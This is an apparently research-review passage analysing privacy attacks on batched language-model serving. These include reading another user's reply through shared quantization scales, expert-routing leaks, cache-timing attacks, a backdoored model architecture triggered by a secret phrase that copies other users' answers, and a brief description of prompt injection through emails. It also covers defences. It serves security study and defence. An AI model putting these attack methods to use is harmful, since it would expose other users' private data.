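The server divides each activation by the scale and rounds the result to a whole number. Multiplying that number by the scale gives an approximation of the original activation. In per-tensor quantization, max and min come from the whole table of activations, which includes activations for every user's tokens in the batch.

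Suppose the attacker's token has values between −4 and 4, and one of them is 0.27. The victim's values determine what happens to it:

| Range of the whole batch | Scale | 0.27 in steps | Rounded | Value after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 to 4 | 0.0314 | 8.61 | 9 | 0.282 |
| −4 to 6 | 0.0392 | 6.89 | 7 | 0.275 |
| −8 to 8 | 0.0627 | 4.30 | 4 | 0.251 |

The attacker sent the same input each time, but the next step of the calculation starts from a different number.

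This leak is more serious than one caused by a change in the order of additions, because the largest and smallest values in Bob's message enter Alice's calculation directly. "My test was positive" and "My test was negative" can therefore give her different logits even if they have the same number of tokens.

A single layer reveals little about the victim's token because the attacker's values reflect at most two numbers from it, and none if the attacker's own values are more extreme in both directions. But every layer calculates its own scales, and the token that sets the maximum in one layer may set only the minimum, or neither, in the next. Foerster and colleagues argue that the more layers there are, the less likely two different tokens are to have the same overall effect.

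### Recovering a reply token by token

The attack targets the decode phase, so in a batch of two the table has one row for the attacker's token and one for the victim's. The attacker recovers text that the model is writing for the victim, so the direct result is the reply and not the prompt. The method works as follows:

1. The attacker's request runs beside the victim's. At each step, the attacker records their own token and the logprob of the most likely next token.
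2. Afterwards, the attacker repeats the first step with a candidate token in the victim's place and compares the new logprob with the recorded one.
3. If the two differ by less than 0.000001, the attacker accepts the candidate. Otherwise they try another.
4. The attacker adds the accepted token to the recovered text and moves on to the next step, using that text as context.

To save time, the attacker tries the candidates in order of their probability after the text recovered so far. Suppose this text is "Your test was" and the recorded logprob is −1.204318. With made-up numbers, the search might look like this:

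| Candidate | Attacker's logprob beside it | Difference from the record | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a" | −1.203977 | 0.000341 | Reject |
| "negative" | −1.204902 | 0.000584 | Reject |
| "positive" | −1.204318 | Less than 0.000001 | Accept |

The victim's request has to share a batch with the attacker's only once, whereas the attack on expert-choice routing needed several hundred shared batches to recover a five-letter word.

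Under greedy decoding, the model emits the most likely token, so the attacker needs only that token's logprob from the service. If the service returns no logprobs, the attacker can't easily estimate them by bisection, because bisection takes many queries under identical conditions and the shared step happens only once.

### What a local copy provides

With white-box access, the attacker can load any text into the model's KV cache. To test a candidate, they load their own recorded tokens on one side and the recovered text on the other, then run a single pass. The provider doesn't see these tests, and other customers can't interfere with them. The attacker can also use any recorded reply, including one that the server sampled at random.

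However, the copy must reproduce the server's logprobs to within about a millionth. Wimbauer and colleagues found that the same model's logprobs can differ by much more than that across GPUs and serving programs. An attacker would therefore probably need the same hardware and software as the provider, as well as the same weights. Foerster and colleagues don't report testing the copy on a different system from the target.

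An attacker without the weights has to test candidates through the API. Each test needs a batch made up only of the attacker's requests, including the original and one that contains the candidate. Another user's request in the batch can change the quantization scale and spoil the comparison.

The black-box version also requires greedy decoding, because the attacker has to make the model write the same reply again. If the server samples and each recorded token has a probability of 80%, the chance of getting the same 20 tokens a second time is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. At 50% per token, it is about one in a million.

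The candidate must also pass through the model as a single decode token, at the same moment as the matching token of the attacker's reply. A customer can put the candidate in a prompt, but the server would normally process it during prefill, with the rest of the prompt. Foerster and colleagues don't explain how the attacker would meet this requirement, and they report no attack on a language model through an API.

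### The results on language models

Foerster and colleagues tested three small models on texts of up to 20 tokens, making 100 attempts for each combination of model and text. They ran the models on Intel processors and stopped any attempt that took more than four hours. Although they had access to all the logits, they used only the top logprob.

| Model | Source of the secret text | Attempts finished out of 100 | Tokens recovered correctly | Average candidates tested per token |
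|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-1M | Children's stories | 100 | 100% | 424 |
| TinyStories-1M | Wikipedia | 12 | 99.6% | 8,095 |
| TinyStories-1M | News | 8 | 100% | 7,489 |
| Pythia-70M | Wikipedia | 96 | 99.6% | 1,343 |
| SmolLM2-135M | Wikipedia | 88 | 100% | 985 |

The accuracy figures cover only finished attempts. Leaving out unfinished attempts makes a modest difference for the two general-purpose models, but with TinyStories-1M, about nine in ten attempts on texts unlike its training data did not finish. Trying candidates in random order would take about 25,000 tests per token.

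The first token took the most tests, between 5,000 and 7,000, because the attacker has no context for ranking the candidates. On children's stories, each later token took an average of 20 to 65 tests with TinyStories-1M, and between 200 and 2,500 with the general-purpose models.

Foerster and colleagues consider the poor results on unfamiliar text unrealistic, since a real victim's reply comes from the model itself and should fit its predictions well. This is probably true of most of the reply, but the most private parts, such as a name or account number, are often the hardest to predict. An attacker with a local copy of the model could still find them by testing more of the vocabulary.

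### The missing prompt

A larger problem is that the secret texts in these tests had no preceding context. In a real conversation, the server processes the victim's prompt before generating the reply, and the prompt affects the activations of every later token through attention.

Suppose the victim asks "What does my blood test show?" and the model starts its answer with "Your". An attacker who tests "Your" without the question in the cache gets different activations, and so probably a different scale and logprob. The right candidate would then fail the test. The same happens if the attacker's request joins the batch halfway through the victim's reply, because the attacker's cache also lacks the earlier part of the reply.

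Foerster and colleagues' method loads only the recovered text into the cache, and they don't discuss how to account for the prompt. If the prompt were one of a few known messages, an attacker could repeat the search for each one. An attacker might also be able to target the prompt directly during prefill, but the server then processes many of the victim's tokens in the same pass. Foerster and colleagues chose the decode phase partly to avoid these more complex interactions.

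Their experiments on images show how much the attack depends on an exact match. They trained three networks to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection with 10,000 test images in ten classes. The attacker's image, called the probe, shared a batch with the victim's image. The attacker compared all ten of the probe's logits with those the network produced for the probe when it was batched with each candidate image.

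When the victim's image was among the candidates, the attack nearly always found it:

| Network | Random probe | Probe chosen with a local copy |
|---|---|---|
| Simple network, 3 convolutional layers | 8 out of 10 | 10 out of 10 |
| ResNet18, 18 layers | 10 out of 10 | 10 out of 10 |
| ResNet50, 50 layers | 10 out of 10 | 10 out of 10 |

The chosen probes had a small range of activations in many layers, so the victim's image had more influence on the scales. A random probe with large values can set the scales by itself and hide the effect of the victim's image. This matters most in a network with few layers.

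When Foerster and colleagues removed the victim's image from the candidates, the attacker tried to infer which digit it showed. The closest candidate showed the right digit in 16% of 50 attempts on the simple network, 14% on ResNet18 and 10% on ResNet50. Random guessing would average 10% and would reach 16% or more in about one in eight sets of 50 attempts, so even the best result is weak evidence that the attack can reveal the digit.

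The scales contain information about the digit. On average, more than half of the ten images with the most similar scales to a given image showed the same digit. But the attacker sees only their effect on the probe's logits, and similar scales don't reliably produce similar effects. For text, this suggests that a candidate with nearly the right context may be no easier to recognise than one with completely wrong context.

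### Does filling the batch reduce it to two?

All the experiments used batches of two. Foerster and colleagues suggest that an attacker can reduce a batch of N to this simpler case by submitting N − 1 identical requests.

For the scale, they are right. If a is the largest value in the attacker's token and s the largest in the victim's, then

max(a, a, …, a, s) = max(a, s)

and the same is true of the minimum. In the example above, 31 copies of the attacker's token would still have values between −4 and 4, and a victim's token with values between −8 and 8 would still change 0.282 to 0.251.

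But the copies have to stay identical throughout the reply. If the server samples, they soon contain different tokens. With continuous batching, they may also start in different passes, and a copy that starts one pass late stays one token behind the others. The attacker knows all of these tokens and could account for them, but the differences make the victim's token harder to detect. If one copy's values range from −4 to 4 and another's from −6 to 6, a victim's token with values between −5 and 5 doesn't change the scale, because the second copy's range is already wider.

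Batch size matters too, because adding rows to a table can change the order of additions, as the tests on batch invariance showed. A candidate test with two entries could therefore miss a match from a batch of 32, even if the scales were identical. The attacker would have to know the batch size and run each test with 31 copies of their own request.

The most serious complication is a stranger's request in the batch, because the attacker then has to guess two tokens at once. With 1,000 plausible candidates for each token, the attacker faces a million combinations at every step. If the stranger joins at the tenth step, the attacker can still recover the first nine tokens without this extra work, but not the rest.

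Foerster and colleagues acknowledge that larger batches may add noise, but expect the leak to remain because every entry can still influence the scale. This is plausible, but they didn't test whether the attacker can still identify a token in a larger batch.

### How much noise the attack can tolerate

Foerster and colleagues didn't run the attack with added noise either, but they did measure how consistent a live service's logprobs are. They sent "Hello my name is" 20 times at temperature 0 to a Llama model through OpenRouter, always using the same provider, Crusoe. The logprobs of the first three output tokens varied visibly between runs.

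One possible reason is that the provider used different hardware or software for different requests. Providers may also modify the sampling procedure in ways customers can't see, so a temperature of 0 doesn't guarantee greedy decoding.

The results for Pythia-70M allow a rough estimate of how much such noise would hinder the attack. The attack got 0.4% of the tokens wrong after testing 1,343 candidates per token on average, so about three in a million wrong candidates passed the test. Suppose noise forced the attacker to accept differences of up to 0.0001, 100 times the original limit. If the logprobs of wrong candidates are spread evenly at this scale, wrong candidates would pass 100 times as often, and up to a third of the tokens would be wrong. Each wrong token would also give the attacker the wrong context for the next one.

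The attacker can repeat the candidate tests and average the results, but they can't average the recorded logprobs, because the victim's reply normally appears beside the attacker's only once.

### Which servers share a scale?

Foerster and colleagues found vulnerable settings in four widely used programs. "Default" in this table means that an operator who turns on this kind of quantization gets a shared scale without asking for it. It doesn't mean that the program quantizes activations without being told to.

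| Program | Vulnerable setting | Number format | Shared scale by default? |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM | Online quantization with `fp8` | FP8 | Yes, but see below |
| SGLang | `fp8dq-per_tensor` | FP8 | No, operators must choose it |
| ONNX Runtime | `quantize_dynamic()` | INT8 | Yes |
| PyTorch | `PerTensor` in `torch.ao.quantization` | FP8 or INT8 | Yes |

ONNX Runtime and PyTorch run many kinds of models, while vLLM and SGLang specialise in language models. Küchler and colleagues found that more than 200 models published on Hugging Face also leak information between batch entries because of dynamic quantization.

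The entry for vLLM is too broad. An earlier version of vLLM's source code already used one scale per token in ordinary linear layers whenever NVIDIA's CUTLASS library supported FP8 on the GPU. It used a shared scale only on GPUs where CUTLASS didn't support FP8, probably including AMD's. On NVIDIA GPUs without FP8 hardware, vLLM quantized only the weights, so there was no activation scale to share.

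In vLLM's current documentation, *Online Quantization* (October 2026), the `fp8_per_tensor` setting uses one activation scale for the whole table. The documentation notes that linear layers use per-token scales on some GPUs, including NVIDIA's Ada and Hopper generations. This exception doesn't mention the experts of an MoE model, so those may still share a scale on the same GPUs. Operators can also choose `fp8_per_block`, which gives every 128 activations of a token their own scale, so it never combines two users' values.

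The table's entries for SGLang, ONNX Runtime and PyTorch follow the survey by Foerster and colleagues, and later software versions may differ. SGLang's other dynamic settings, including `fp8dq-per_row` and `int8dq`, use separate scales, as does DeepSpeed's ZeroQuant. TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's program for serving language models, uses static scales in its default FP8 mode, which avoids the leak.

Unlike the whole numbers in the formula above, FP8 is a floating-point format, with finer steps near zero. The server usually gets the scale by dividing the largest absolute value in the batch by 448, the maximum of the common FP8 variant. A value of 0.27 then becomes 0.268 whether the largest value is 4 or 8, because doubling the scale leaves the rounding of most values unchanged. If the largest value is 7, the result is 0.281. FP8 can therefore leak too, but some changes in the victim's values have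 little or no effect on the attacker's. Foerster and colleagues give the formula only for INT8 and report no separate results for FP8, although vLLM's and SGLang's vulnerable settings use it.

### One scale per token

If each token has its own scale, the victim's values don't affect how the attacker's values are quantized. In the first example, the attacker's values range from −4 to 4, so 0.27 becomes 0.282 whatever the victim sends. The attacker's scale contains no information about the victim, so the attacker can't learn anything about the victim from it, even with more queries or more precise logprobs.

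Separate scales also make the model more accurate. A token with values between −1 and 1 is rounded in steps of 2/255, or about 0.008. If it shares a scale with a token whose values range from −8 to 8, its steps are eight times as large. Activations in language models often differ this much between tokens, which is one reason many developers had already moved to per-token scales.

The extra storage is small. A token with 4,096 activations of 8 bits each takes up 4,096 bytes, and a 32-bit scale adds four more. The scale hardly complicates matrix multiplication either, because it is the same for the whole row:

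scale · q₁ · w₁ + scale · q₂ · w₂ = scale · (q₁ · w₁ + q₂ · w₂)

Here q₁ and q₂ are the rounded activations and w₁ and w₂ the weights. The server can add up the products of the 8-bit numbers, then multiply the sum by the token's scale.

Per-token scales can even be faster than a shared scale on GPUs. A shared scale depends on the largest value in the whole table, so the cores must combine their results before any of them can start rounding. With per-token scales, each core can process its own rows without waiting for the others. According to comments in vLLM's earlier code, the reason for using per-token scales is better performance.

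The main drawback is that operators need kernels that can handle a separate scale for each row. vLLM's earlier code used a shared scale elsewhere because the PyTorch routine it relied on supported only that. vLLM has offered per-token scales as a separate option for AMD GPUs since version 0.7.3. According to vLLM's *PTPC-FP8*, an announcement by AMD and the company Embedded LLM, this option is about as fast as other FP8 methods and much closer in accuracy to the unquantized model.

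## Can an attacker meet these conditions on a real service?

An attacker can probably meet some of these conditions on a real service, but meeting all of them at once looks very difficult. Reaching the same machine as another customer seems feasible, and on a lightly used service the two may be its only users. It is much harder to surround a chosen victim's request with 31 of the attacker's own, or to make the victim send the same secret hundreds of times. A literature search found no attack through the contents of a batch on a commercial service, but researchers have detected leaks through response times at seven commercial providers.

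Each of the three attacks on other users makes its own demands:

| Condition | Changing an answer by filling experts (Hayes and colleagues) | Extracting a prompt through expert choice (Yona and colleagues) | Reading a reply through a shared scale (Foerster and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose logits the attacker reads | The victim's, or those of an identical copy | The attacker's own | The attacker's own (top logprob only) |
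| Co-location | In every trial, or once after practice on a copy | In every query | For as much of the reply as the attacker wants to read |
| Victim's position | Last | After the probe in one query, before it in the next | Any |
| Share of the other entries | All 7 | All 31 | The only other one, or N − 1 identical requests |
| Times the target must appear | Up to 1,000, or once after practice on a copy | Up to about 100 per token, or 2 to check a complete guess | Once |
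| Local copy of the model | Not needed | Needed | Optional, but without it the attacker needs all-attacker batches and greedy decoding |
| Server setting | First-come routing with a tight capacity limit | Experts that choose between users' tokens | One quantization scale for the whole batch |

The server setting matters most, because the other conditions are irrelevant without it. Many MoE language models drop no tokens when answering users, no deployed text generator is known to let experts choose among different users' tokens, and many servers give each token its own scale.

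### Reaching the victim's replica

A large service runs many copies of a model, called replicas, and a gateway decides which replica handles each request. If the gateway picks one of N replicas at random and the attacker sends a requests, the chance that at least one of them reaches the victim's replica is

1 − (1 − 1/N)ᵃ

With 100 replicas and 50 requests, this is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. With 300 requests, it is about 95%. These figures and the estimates that follow are illustrative and were not measured on any service.

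Real gateways rarely choose at random. *PackServe* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares ten existing ways of placing requests with a new one, which runs on a cluster of more than 1,000 GPUs for software agents. The simplest alternative to random placement sends each request to the least busy replica, which would spread the attacker's requests more evenly. If 100 replicas were equally idle, 50 simultaneous requests would reach 50 different ones, raising the chance of reaching a particular replica from 39% to 50%.

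The attacker doesn't have to know when the victim will send a request, because they could keep long replies running on many replicas and wait. With 300 replies, each producing one token every 30 milliseconds, the attacker would pay for 10,000 tokens a second, or 36 million an hour. At $1 per million tokens, that is $36 an hour. A limit on simultaneous requests per account would be a bigger obstacle than the price.

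Other gateways send a request to a replica that already has the start of the prompt in its KV cache, which avoids processing that text again. On the platform that Tan and colleagues studied, cached tokens made up 77.7% of all input tokens, which is a strong reason to take the cache into account when routing requests. This could help an attacker who knows how the victim's prompts begin. Suppose a legal application puts the same 3,000 words of instructions before every question. An attacker who has obtained those instructions could start their own prompts with them, and the gateway might send these prompts to the replicas that serve the application.

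Nobody appears to have tested this on a language model service, but research on other cloud services suggests that it could work. *Bit of a Close Talker* (Shao, Nazari and colleagues, 2025) studies serverless computing, in which a provider runs customers' code on request and chooses the machine. One of the schedulers tested in the paper places code according to the software packages it needs. In a simulated cluster of 1,000 machines, attackers who requested the same packages as the victim reached the victim's machine almost every time, while those who ignored the packages never did. Routing by prompt prefix could likewise help attackers who know the prefix and keep others away.

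The comparison is limited because a popular prefix may be cached on many replicas, so knowing it narrows the search less. The gateway may also keep each customer's cached text separate, in which case copying another customer's prefix wouldn't send the attacker's requests to the same replica.

PackServe also tries to concentrate requests on fewer replicas. Among the replicas that can respond fast enough and don't have to reprocess too much text, it favours those already generating more replies. An attacker's request is therefore more likely to run alongside another user's request than under a policy that favours idle replicas, but it is also more likely to run alongside several other users' requests at once.

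Attackers have shared machines on real clouds. *A Placement Vulnerability Study in Multi-tenant Public Clouds* (2015) describes co-location on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as "surprisingly simple and cheap". More recently, Shao and colleagues placed code from different accounts on the same machine in Microsoft's Azure Functions. Even at about 100 calls a second, though, their code spread to at most four machines, so they could not cover the service by brute force. On a test cluster of 50 machines, they reached roughly half of the victim's instances under most schedulers, but with most of the methods that scatter requests widely, fewer than one in ten of the attacker's placements landed beside the victim.

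All of this applies to an attacker who wants a particular victim. An attacker willing to read any stranger's reply only needs to share a replica with another user, which happens all the time on a busy service. This makes the quantization attack more plausible than the expert-choice attack, because the quantization attack needs the secret only once.

### Sharing the same pass

Once two requests on a replica are both decoding, they normally share a batch until one ends. On the platform described by Tan and colleagues, decoding took up 78.4% of requests' total time, including waits between tokens, so an attacker who targets replies can operate during most of a request's lifetime.

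PackServe leaves running requests where they are, as Foerster and colleagues assume. But Tan and colleagues also describe Llumnix, a system that moves running requests and their caches from one replica to another. On such a service, a request sharing a replica with the attacker's could be moved away in the middle of a sentence.

The two attacks on experts, as tested, target prompts instead of replies. A server can process a short prompt in a single pass, which usually takes a few tens of milliseconds. (Tan and colleagues worked with targets of 30 and 50 milliseconds per token.) The attacker's seven or 31 requests would all have to enter the model in that pass. If they arrived a tenth of a second late, the server would already have processed the victim's prompt. The attacker has more time when the replica is busy, because new requests wait in a queue and several may enter together.

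Arrival times could also decide the order of the batch. If the server orders new requests by arrival, an attacker can put the victim's request last, as the attack by Hayes and colleagues requires, by sending seven requests just before it. For the expert-choice attack, the probe would have to arrive just before the victim's message in one query and just after it in the next. Both groups assembled their batches themselves, so neither tested this.

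Services also don't tell customers which requests shared a batch. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) includes a study, with no attacker, of whether the other requests in a batch change a model's refusals when vLLM uses continuous batching. The study could verify that requests had shared a batch in only 22.1% of cases. It found no overall effect, but it could detect only changes of about 4.7 percentage points or more. It could have missed a larger effect if many of the requests actually ran separately.

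A quantization scale shared across a batch might reveal that another user's request is in the batch. The attacker could run a request alone, record its logprobs, then send it again later and look for differences. The differences wouldn't show whose request was in the batch.

### Keeping strangers out of the batch

Suppose a batch has 32 places, one of them taken by the victim. If every other place goes to the attacker with a probability equal to the attacker's share of the traffic, independently of the rest, then

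chance of holding all 31 places = share³¹

An attacker with 90% of the traffic holds all of them about 4% of the time. With 50% of the traffic, the chance is about 5 in 10 billion.

Even the 4% requires the attacker to send nine requests for every one from all other customers combined. The two-week record analysed by Tan and colleagues contains 10.1 million requests, or about eight a second. On a service of that size, an attacker would have to add about 75 a second. The provider might respond by adding replicas, and the attacker would then need even more requests to fill them.

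Smaller batches are much easier to control. An attacker who sends half of the traffic fills all three other places in a batch of four 12.5% of the time, and the only other place in a batch of two 50% of the time.

Batches on real services can be this small. In a separate record covering one day, Tan and colleagues found a median of only 0.76 running requests per replica. The average over five minutes ranged from 0.39 to 1.69. If other customers' requests arrive independently and m is the average number running, an attacker finds no strangers on a replica with a probability of e⁻ᵐ. The quantization attack also needs strangers to stay away until the victim's reply ends. On average, as many requests arrive during one request's lifetime as are running at any moment, so the chance that none is present at the start and none arrives later is about e⁻²ᵐ:

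| Average number of strangers | None at the start | None during the whole request |
|---|---|---|
| 0.39 (quietest period) | 68% | 46% |
| 0.76 (median) | 47% | 22% |
| 1.69 (busiest period) | 18% | 3% |
| 3.1 (a tenth of 31 places) | 4.5% | 0.2% |

The batch of two that Foerster and colleagues used is therefore less artificial than it looks. On a platform like this one, an attacker who reached the victim's replica would often share it only with the victim. However, this platform serves software agents with very long prompts, and large chat services may run much fuller batches. Agents also send requests in bursts, so the true chances could differ considerably from those in the table.

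The last row corresponds to the batch of 32 in which the attacker holds 90% of the places, and its 4.5% is close to the earlier 4%. An attacker who needs 31 places could do better by finding a quiet replica and adding 31 requests to it, but normally can't address a replica directly. If the gateway balances the load, the attacker may need 3,100 running requests to have 31 on each of 100 replicas.

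Quiet hours also have drawbacks for the attacker, because there are fewer victims and a provider can serve the remaining requests with fewer replicas. PackServe reduces the number of replicas at all hours. In a comparison of two six-day periods, it used 34.7% fewer replicas than the earlier policy, and each replica handled 36.8% more requests. If the median number of running requests rose by the same proportion, from 0.76 to 1.04, the chance of finding no requests from strangers would fall from 47% to 35%.

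An attacker has much better odds on a small private deployment. If a company runs a single replica for 20 employees, every request goes to that replica, and late in the evening the victim may be the only other user. The attacker has to be a colleague or someone with access to a colleague's account, and such a person may not need logits. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) examines llama-server, the server program that comes with llama.cpp. A client with a valid key could restore the saved state of another client's conversation in 200 out of 200 trials, because the server didn't check who had created that state. The client could then get the model to disclose the contents 63% of the time.

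A dedicated replica, which a provider reserves for one customer, keeps other customers' requests out of the batch. Users of that customer's application can still share a batch with one another, as can two patients using a hospital's chatbot that runs on a dedicated replica. But a patient normally sees only the chatbot's text, and the attacks need scores.

### Influencing what the victim sends

Attackers sometimes know or control part of another user's input. Many applications insert the user's data into a fixed template, which any user may be able to work out. Suppose a clinic's software always sends "Explain this diagnosis to the patient:" followed by one of 200 diagnoses. An attacker who could carry out the expert-choice attack would only have to check the 200 complete prompts, which takes at most 400 queries. For the quantization attack, the template would supply most of the context that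 was missing from the tests, and the attacker could repeat the search for each diagnosis. Both methods stop working if the template also contains a name or a free-text note that the attacker can't guess.

A known template would also help an attacker who wants to corrupt an answer, because they could practise on copies of the likely inputs.

An attacker can also trigger requests on the victim's account through documents. If an assistant summarises every incoming email, the attacker can start a request by sending one. The attacker then has some control over the timing and writes part of the input. If the assistant puts the same private instructions before every email, 500 emails would make it send those instructions to the model 500 times. However, email delivery and the application both add delays, which probably vary by much more than the few tens of milliseconds that one pass takes.

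Repetition is the main obstacle for the expert-choice attack. At 100 queries per token, a five-token secret has to appear about 500 times. Few people would type the same message that often, but an automated job might send it. A job that sends the same input every minute would reach 500 in a little over eight hours if every request landed in a suitable batch. If only 4% did, it would have to send the input about 13,000 times, which would take about nine days. A job that runs once a day would need more than 16 months to send it even 500 times.

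Agents resend the same text more often than people do. An agent works through a task in many steps, and each new request usually contains the earlier instructions, results and messages, so a password from the first step may be in every later request. This repetition would help an attacker, but the KV cache largely removes the advantage. When the server finds the earlier text in its cache, it doesn't run those tokens through the experts again, so they can't compete with the attacker's tokens for a place in an expert.

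The attacker could try to empty the cache first. *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) allows for an attacker who sends unrelated requests until the server discards older entries. The server would then process the victim's text again at the next step, but it would also store the text in the cache again, so the attacker would have to empty the cache again for every query.

An attacker might also trigger more copies of a victim's request by slowing the server down, for example with Fill and Squeeze, if the victim's software resends requests that take too long. But the slowdown would disturb the timing of the attacker's own requests. Nobody appears to have combined the two attacks.

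An attacker who can insert text into a victim's prompts can also try prompt injection, which is simpler. The attacker writes instructions into the email or document, and the model may follow them as if they came from the user. If the assistant can send messages, the attacker could instruct it to forward the secret. Prompt injection doesn't always work, but it doesn't require logits or a particular batch.

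### Noise, rate limits, cost and detection

Differences in hardware, software or batch size can hide the small signals that the quantization and expert-choice attacks need. Hayes and colleagues' attack is less sensitive to these differences because it removes a whole expert's contribution instead of altering a rounded value.

The requests themselves are cheap. To recover a five-letter secret, the expert-choice attack needs about 500 batches, each containing 31 of the attacker's requests, for a total of about 15,500 requests. At up to 40 tokens each, they would contain at most about 620,000 tokens and cost up to 62 cents at $1 per million tokens. If only 4% of the batches were usable, the cost would rise to about $16. Neither figure includes the traffic needed to hold 90% of the places.

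Rate limits are more of a problem. At 60 requests a minute, 15,500 requests take more than four hours. The attacker also has to send 31 of them almost simultaneously, which an account that spaces out its requests can't do. The attacker could use 31 accounts, although a provider can link accounts by payment details or network address.

The quantization attack needs little access to the victim's replica but many candidate tests. At about 1,000 tests per token, a 20-token reply takes 20,000. An attacker with a local copy of the model needs only computing time to run them. Otherwise, each test has to go through the API in a batch with no other users' requests. At the median load in the table, this would happen less than half the time, and the attacker could mistake a test that shared its batch for a wrong guess.

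Tests through the API could also reveal the attacker. Yan and Zhang point out that anyone who guesses a secret token by token must try many different continuations after the same beginning, a pattern that an ordinary customer using the same document rarely produces. Their argument concerns attacks on the cache, but the probes in the expert-choice attack also repeat the text known so far with a different guess each time. A provider could also look for batches filled with near-identical requests or random text. It could not see tests that an attacker runs on a local copy.

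### Timing and cache attacks

An attacker who measures response times can avoid most of these difficulties. Suppose a victim sends a prompt that starts with "My doctor says I have diabetes", and the server stores the processed text in its KV cache. The attacker then sends prompts that start with "My doctor says I have" and a guess. The first token of the reply arrives sooner if the guess is "diabetes" than if it is "asthma", because the server can reuse more of the cached text and has less to process.

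The attacker needs no logits, no local copy of the model and no place in the victim's batch. The attack can start after the victim's request has finished, as long as the text is still in the cache. However, the cache must be shared between customers, and the attacker has to guess the prompt correctly from its first token. Some servers make guessing harder. For example, vLLM matches cached text in blocks, according to Yan and Zhang, so the attacker may have to guess several tokens at once.

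Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, looked for such leaks at 17 commercial providers in September and October 2024. One account, acting as the victim, sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, and a second, acting as the attacker, sent a prompt with the same first 95%. The researchers compared 250 response times for such prompts with 250 for entirely new ones and detected caching at eight providers. At seven of them, including OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure, different customers shared a cache.

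For OpenAI and Azure, this applied only to an embedding model used for search. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared cached text only within an organisation. One request from the victim usually produced a measurable difference.

Gu and colleagues used long prompts and did not try to recover another customer's text, so their test shows that the leak existed but not how much an attacker could have read. A single response time was also an unreliable way to tell cached prompts from new ones. At the six providers with a shared cache where they could measure times from the customer's side, the average precision was between 0.71 and 0.90, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. At least five providers made changes after the researchers reported the results, so their count of shared caches is probably out of date.

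No comparable test exists for the batch attacks. Hayes et al. and Yona et al. each attacked their own copy of Mixtral. Foerster et al. queried a commercial provider, but only to measure how much its logprobs varied.

Several other attacks also avoid the batch. *BlockJack* (Wang, Boy and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks on server memory, describes one that uses the order of replies. Some servers give priority to requests that match more of the cached text, so the reply to a correct guess arrives before the replies to wrong ones.

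*Whisper Leak* (2025) uses the size and timing of the encrypted packets a service sends to the user. The attacker has to observe the victim's network traffic but doesn't need an account. Providers can reduce this leak by sending several tokens in each packet. In simulations, sending five or more removed most of the risk for the models tested, though some services that already sent about that many remained moderately vulnerable.

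*MoEcho* uses traces in the hardware to work out which experts process a user's tokens. It inferred private details in patients' prompts with 99.8% success and reconstructed 92.8% of the model's responses. The attacker's program has to run on the same machine as the victim's and either share a processor core with it or read the GPU's performance counters, neither of which an API customer can do.

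| Attack | What the attacker observes | Same batch needed? | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache timing (Gu and colleagues) | Response times | No | A cache shared between customers |
| Packet analysis (*Whisper Leak*) | Size and timing of encrypted packets | No | Access to the victim's network traffic |
| Hardware traces (*MoEcho*) | Traces of which experts run | No | A program on the same machine |
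| Restoring saved state (*The Illusion of Local Privacy*) | Another client's saved conversation | No | A valid key for the same private server |

Faults in the server software can also break the separation between users. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues sent vLLM and SGLang large numbers of overlapping requests and varied their timing (*Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, 2026). They found 15 potential vulnerabilities, and the developers have confirmed ten. In one case, the server reused cached data from the wrong request, and the victim's answer contained a false value copied from someone else's. In another, a valid request made other users wait 1,361 times as long for their first token, then stopped their replies.

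An ordinary API customer could trigger these faults without reading any scores or controlling the order of a batch. The faults last only until the developers fix them, unlike a routing rule or a quantization setting. Zhao and colleagues found them on their own test servers, using a small model, and did not try to exploit them on a commercial service.

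## How can a provider keep users in a batch separate, and at what cost?

A provider can check before deployment that no calculation in the model combines different users' data, or it can avoid putting two customers in the same batch. The check takes less than half an hour per model and doesn't slow the service down, but it covers only the model and not the server software around it. Separate batches protect against more, but on a busy service they can waste most of the hardware's capacity. Batch-invariant kernels make outputs repeatable but run considerably slower, and they don't stop the attacks on experts or shared scales.

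Per-token scales, larger expert capacity and limits on reported scores each address particular attacks. A general guarantee of batch isolation needs other measures.

### An attacker who can alter the model

In a paper accepted by the IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning, Küchler and colleagues consider an attacker who can change a model's architecture (the sequence of operations it performs) before the provider deploys it. The attacker could be an employee, the hosting company, or someone who converts a popular model to another file format and uploads the result to a public site. They consider such redistributed models the main risk.

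The attacker adds a few operations to the model that do nothing until a request contains a secret phrase. These operations can then copy another user's answer to the attacker or replace it with one the attacker has chosen. This works every time the two requests share a batch, because the model itself moves the data. Copying the answer doesn't reveal the prompt, but the attacker can get it by altering the model's internal values for the victim's request so that the model repeats the question before answering. With the best choice of layer, this worked on 88% to 100% of test texts for three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, compared with 5% to 8% for the unaltered models.

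Unlike an attacker who only sends queries, this attacker doesn't need logits, guesses or control over the rest of the batch. They can't choose whose request is batched with theirs, so they are more likely to spy on random users than on a particular person. Ordinary tests are unlikely to expose the change, because the testers don't know the secret phrase. In one model with more than 4,000 operations, adding 19 was enough to let the attacker both copy and replace answers.

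### Following each user's data through the model

Küchler and colleagues developed the Batch Isolation Checker as a defence. It analyses a model's operations, without using real requests, to try to prove that each user's output depends only on that user's input.

The checker gives each user in the batch a number and attaches it as a label to every value in that user's input. The model's weights get a neutral label because they belong to no user. The checker then goes through the operations in order and works out which users could have influenced each result. It only needs to store the lowest and highest of those users' numbers, not the full list. The result depends on one user if the two numbers are equal and on at least two users if they differ.

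Suppose Alice is user 1 in a batch of three, and the server rounds everyone's values with a shared scale:

| Value | Lowest and highest label |
|---|---|
| Alice's activations | 1, 1 |
| Alice's activations multiplied by the weights | 1, 1 |
| Largest value in the whole batch | 1, 3 |
| Alice's activations after rounding with the shared scale | 1, 3 |

Alice's output should have the labels 1 and 1. Here it has 1 and 3, so the checker reports a leak. If each token had a separate scale, the largest value would come from Alice's row, and the labels would stay 1 and 1.

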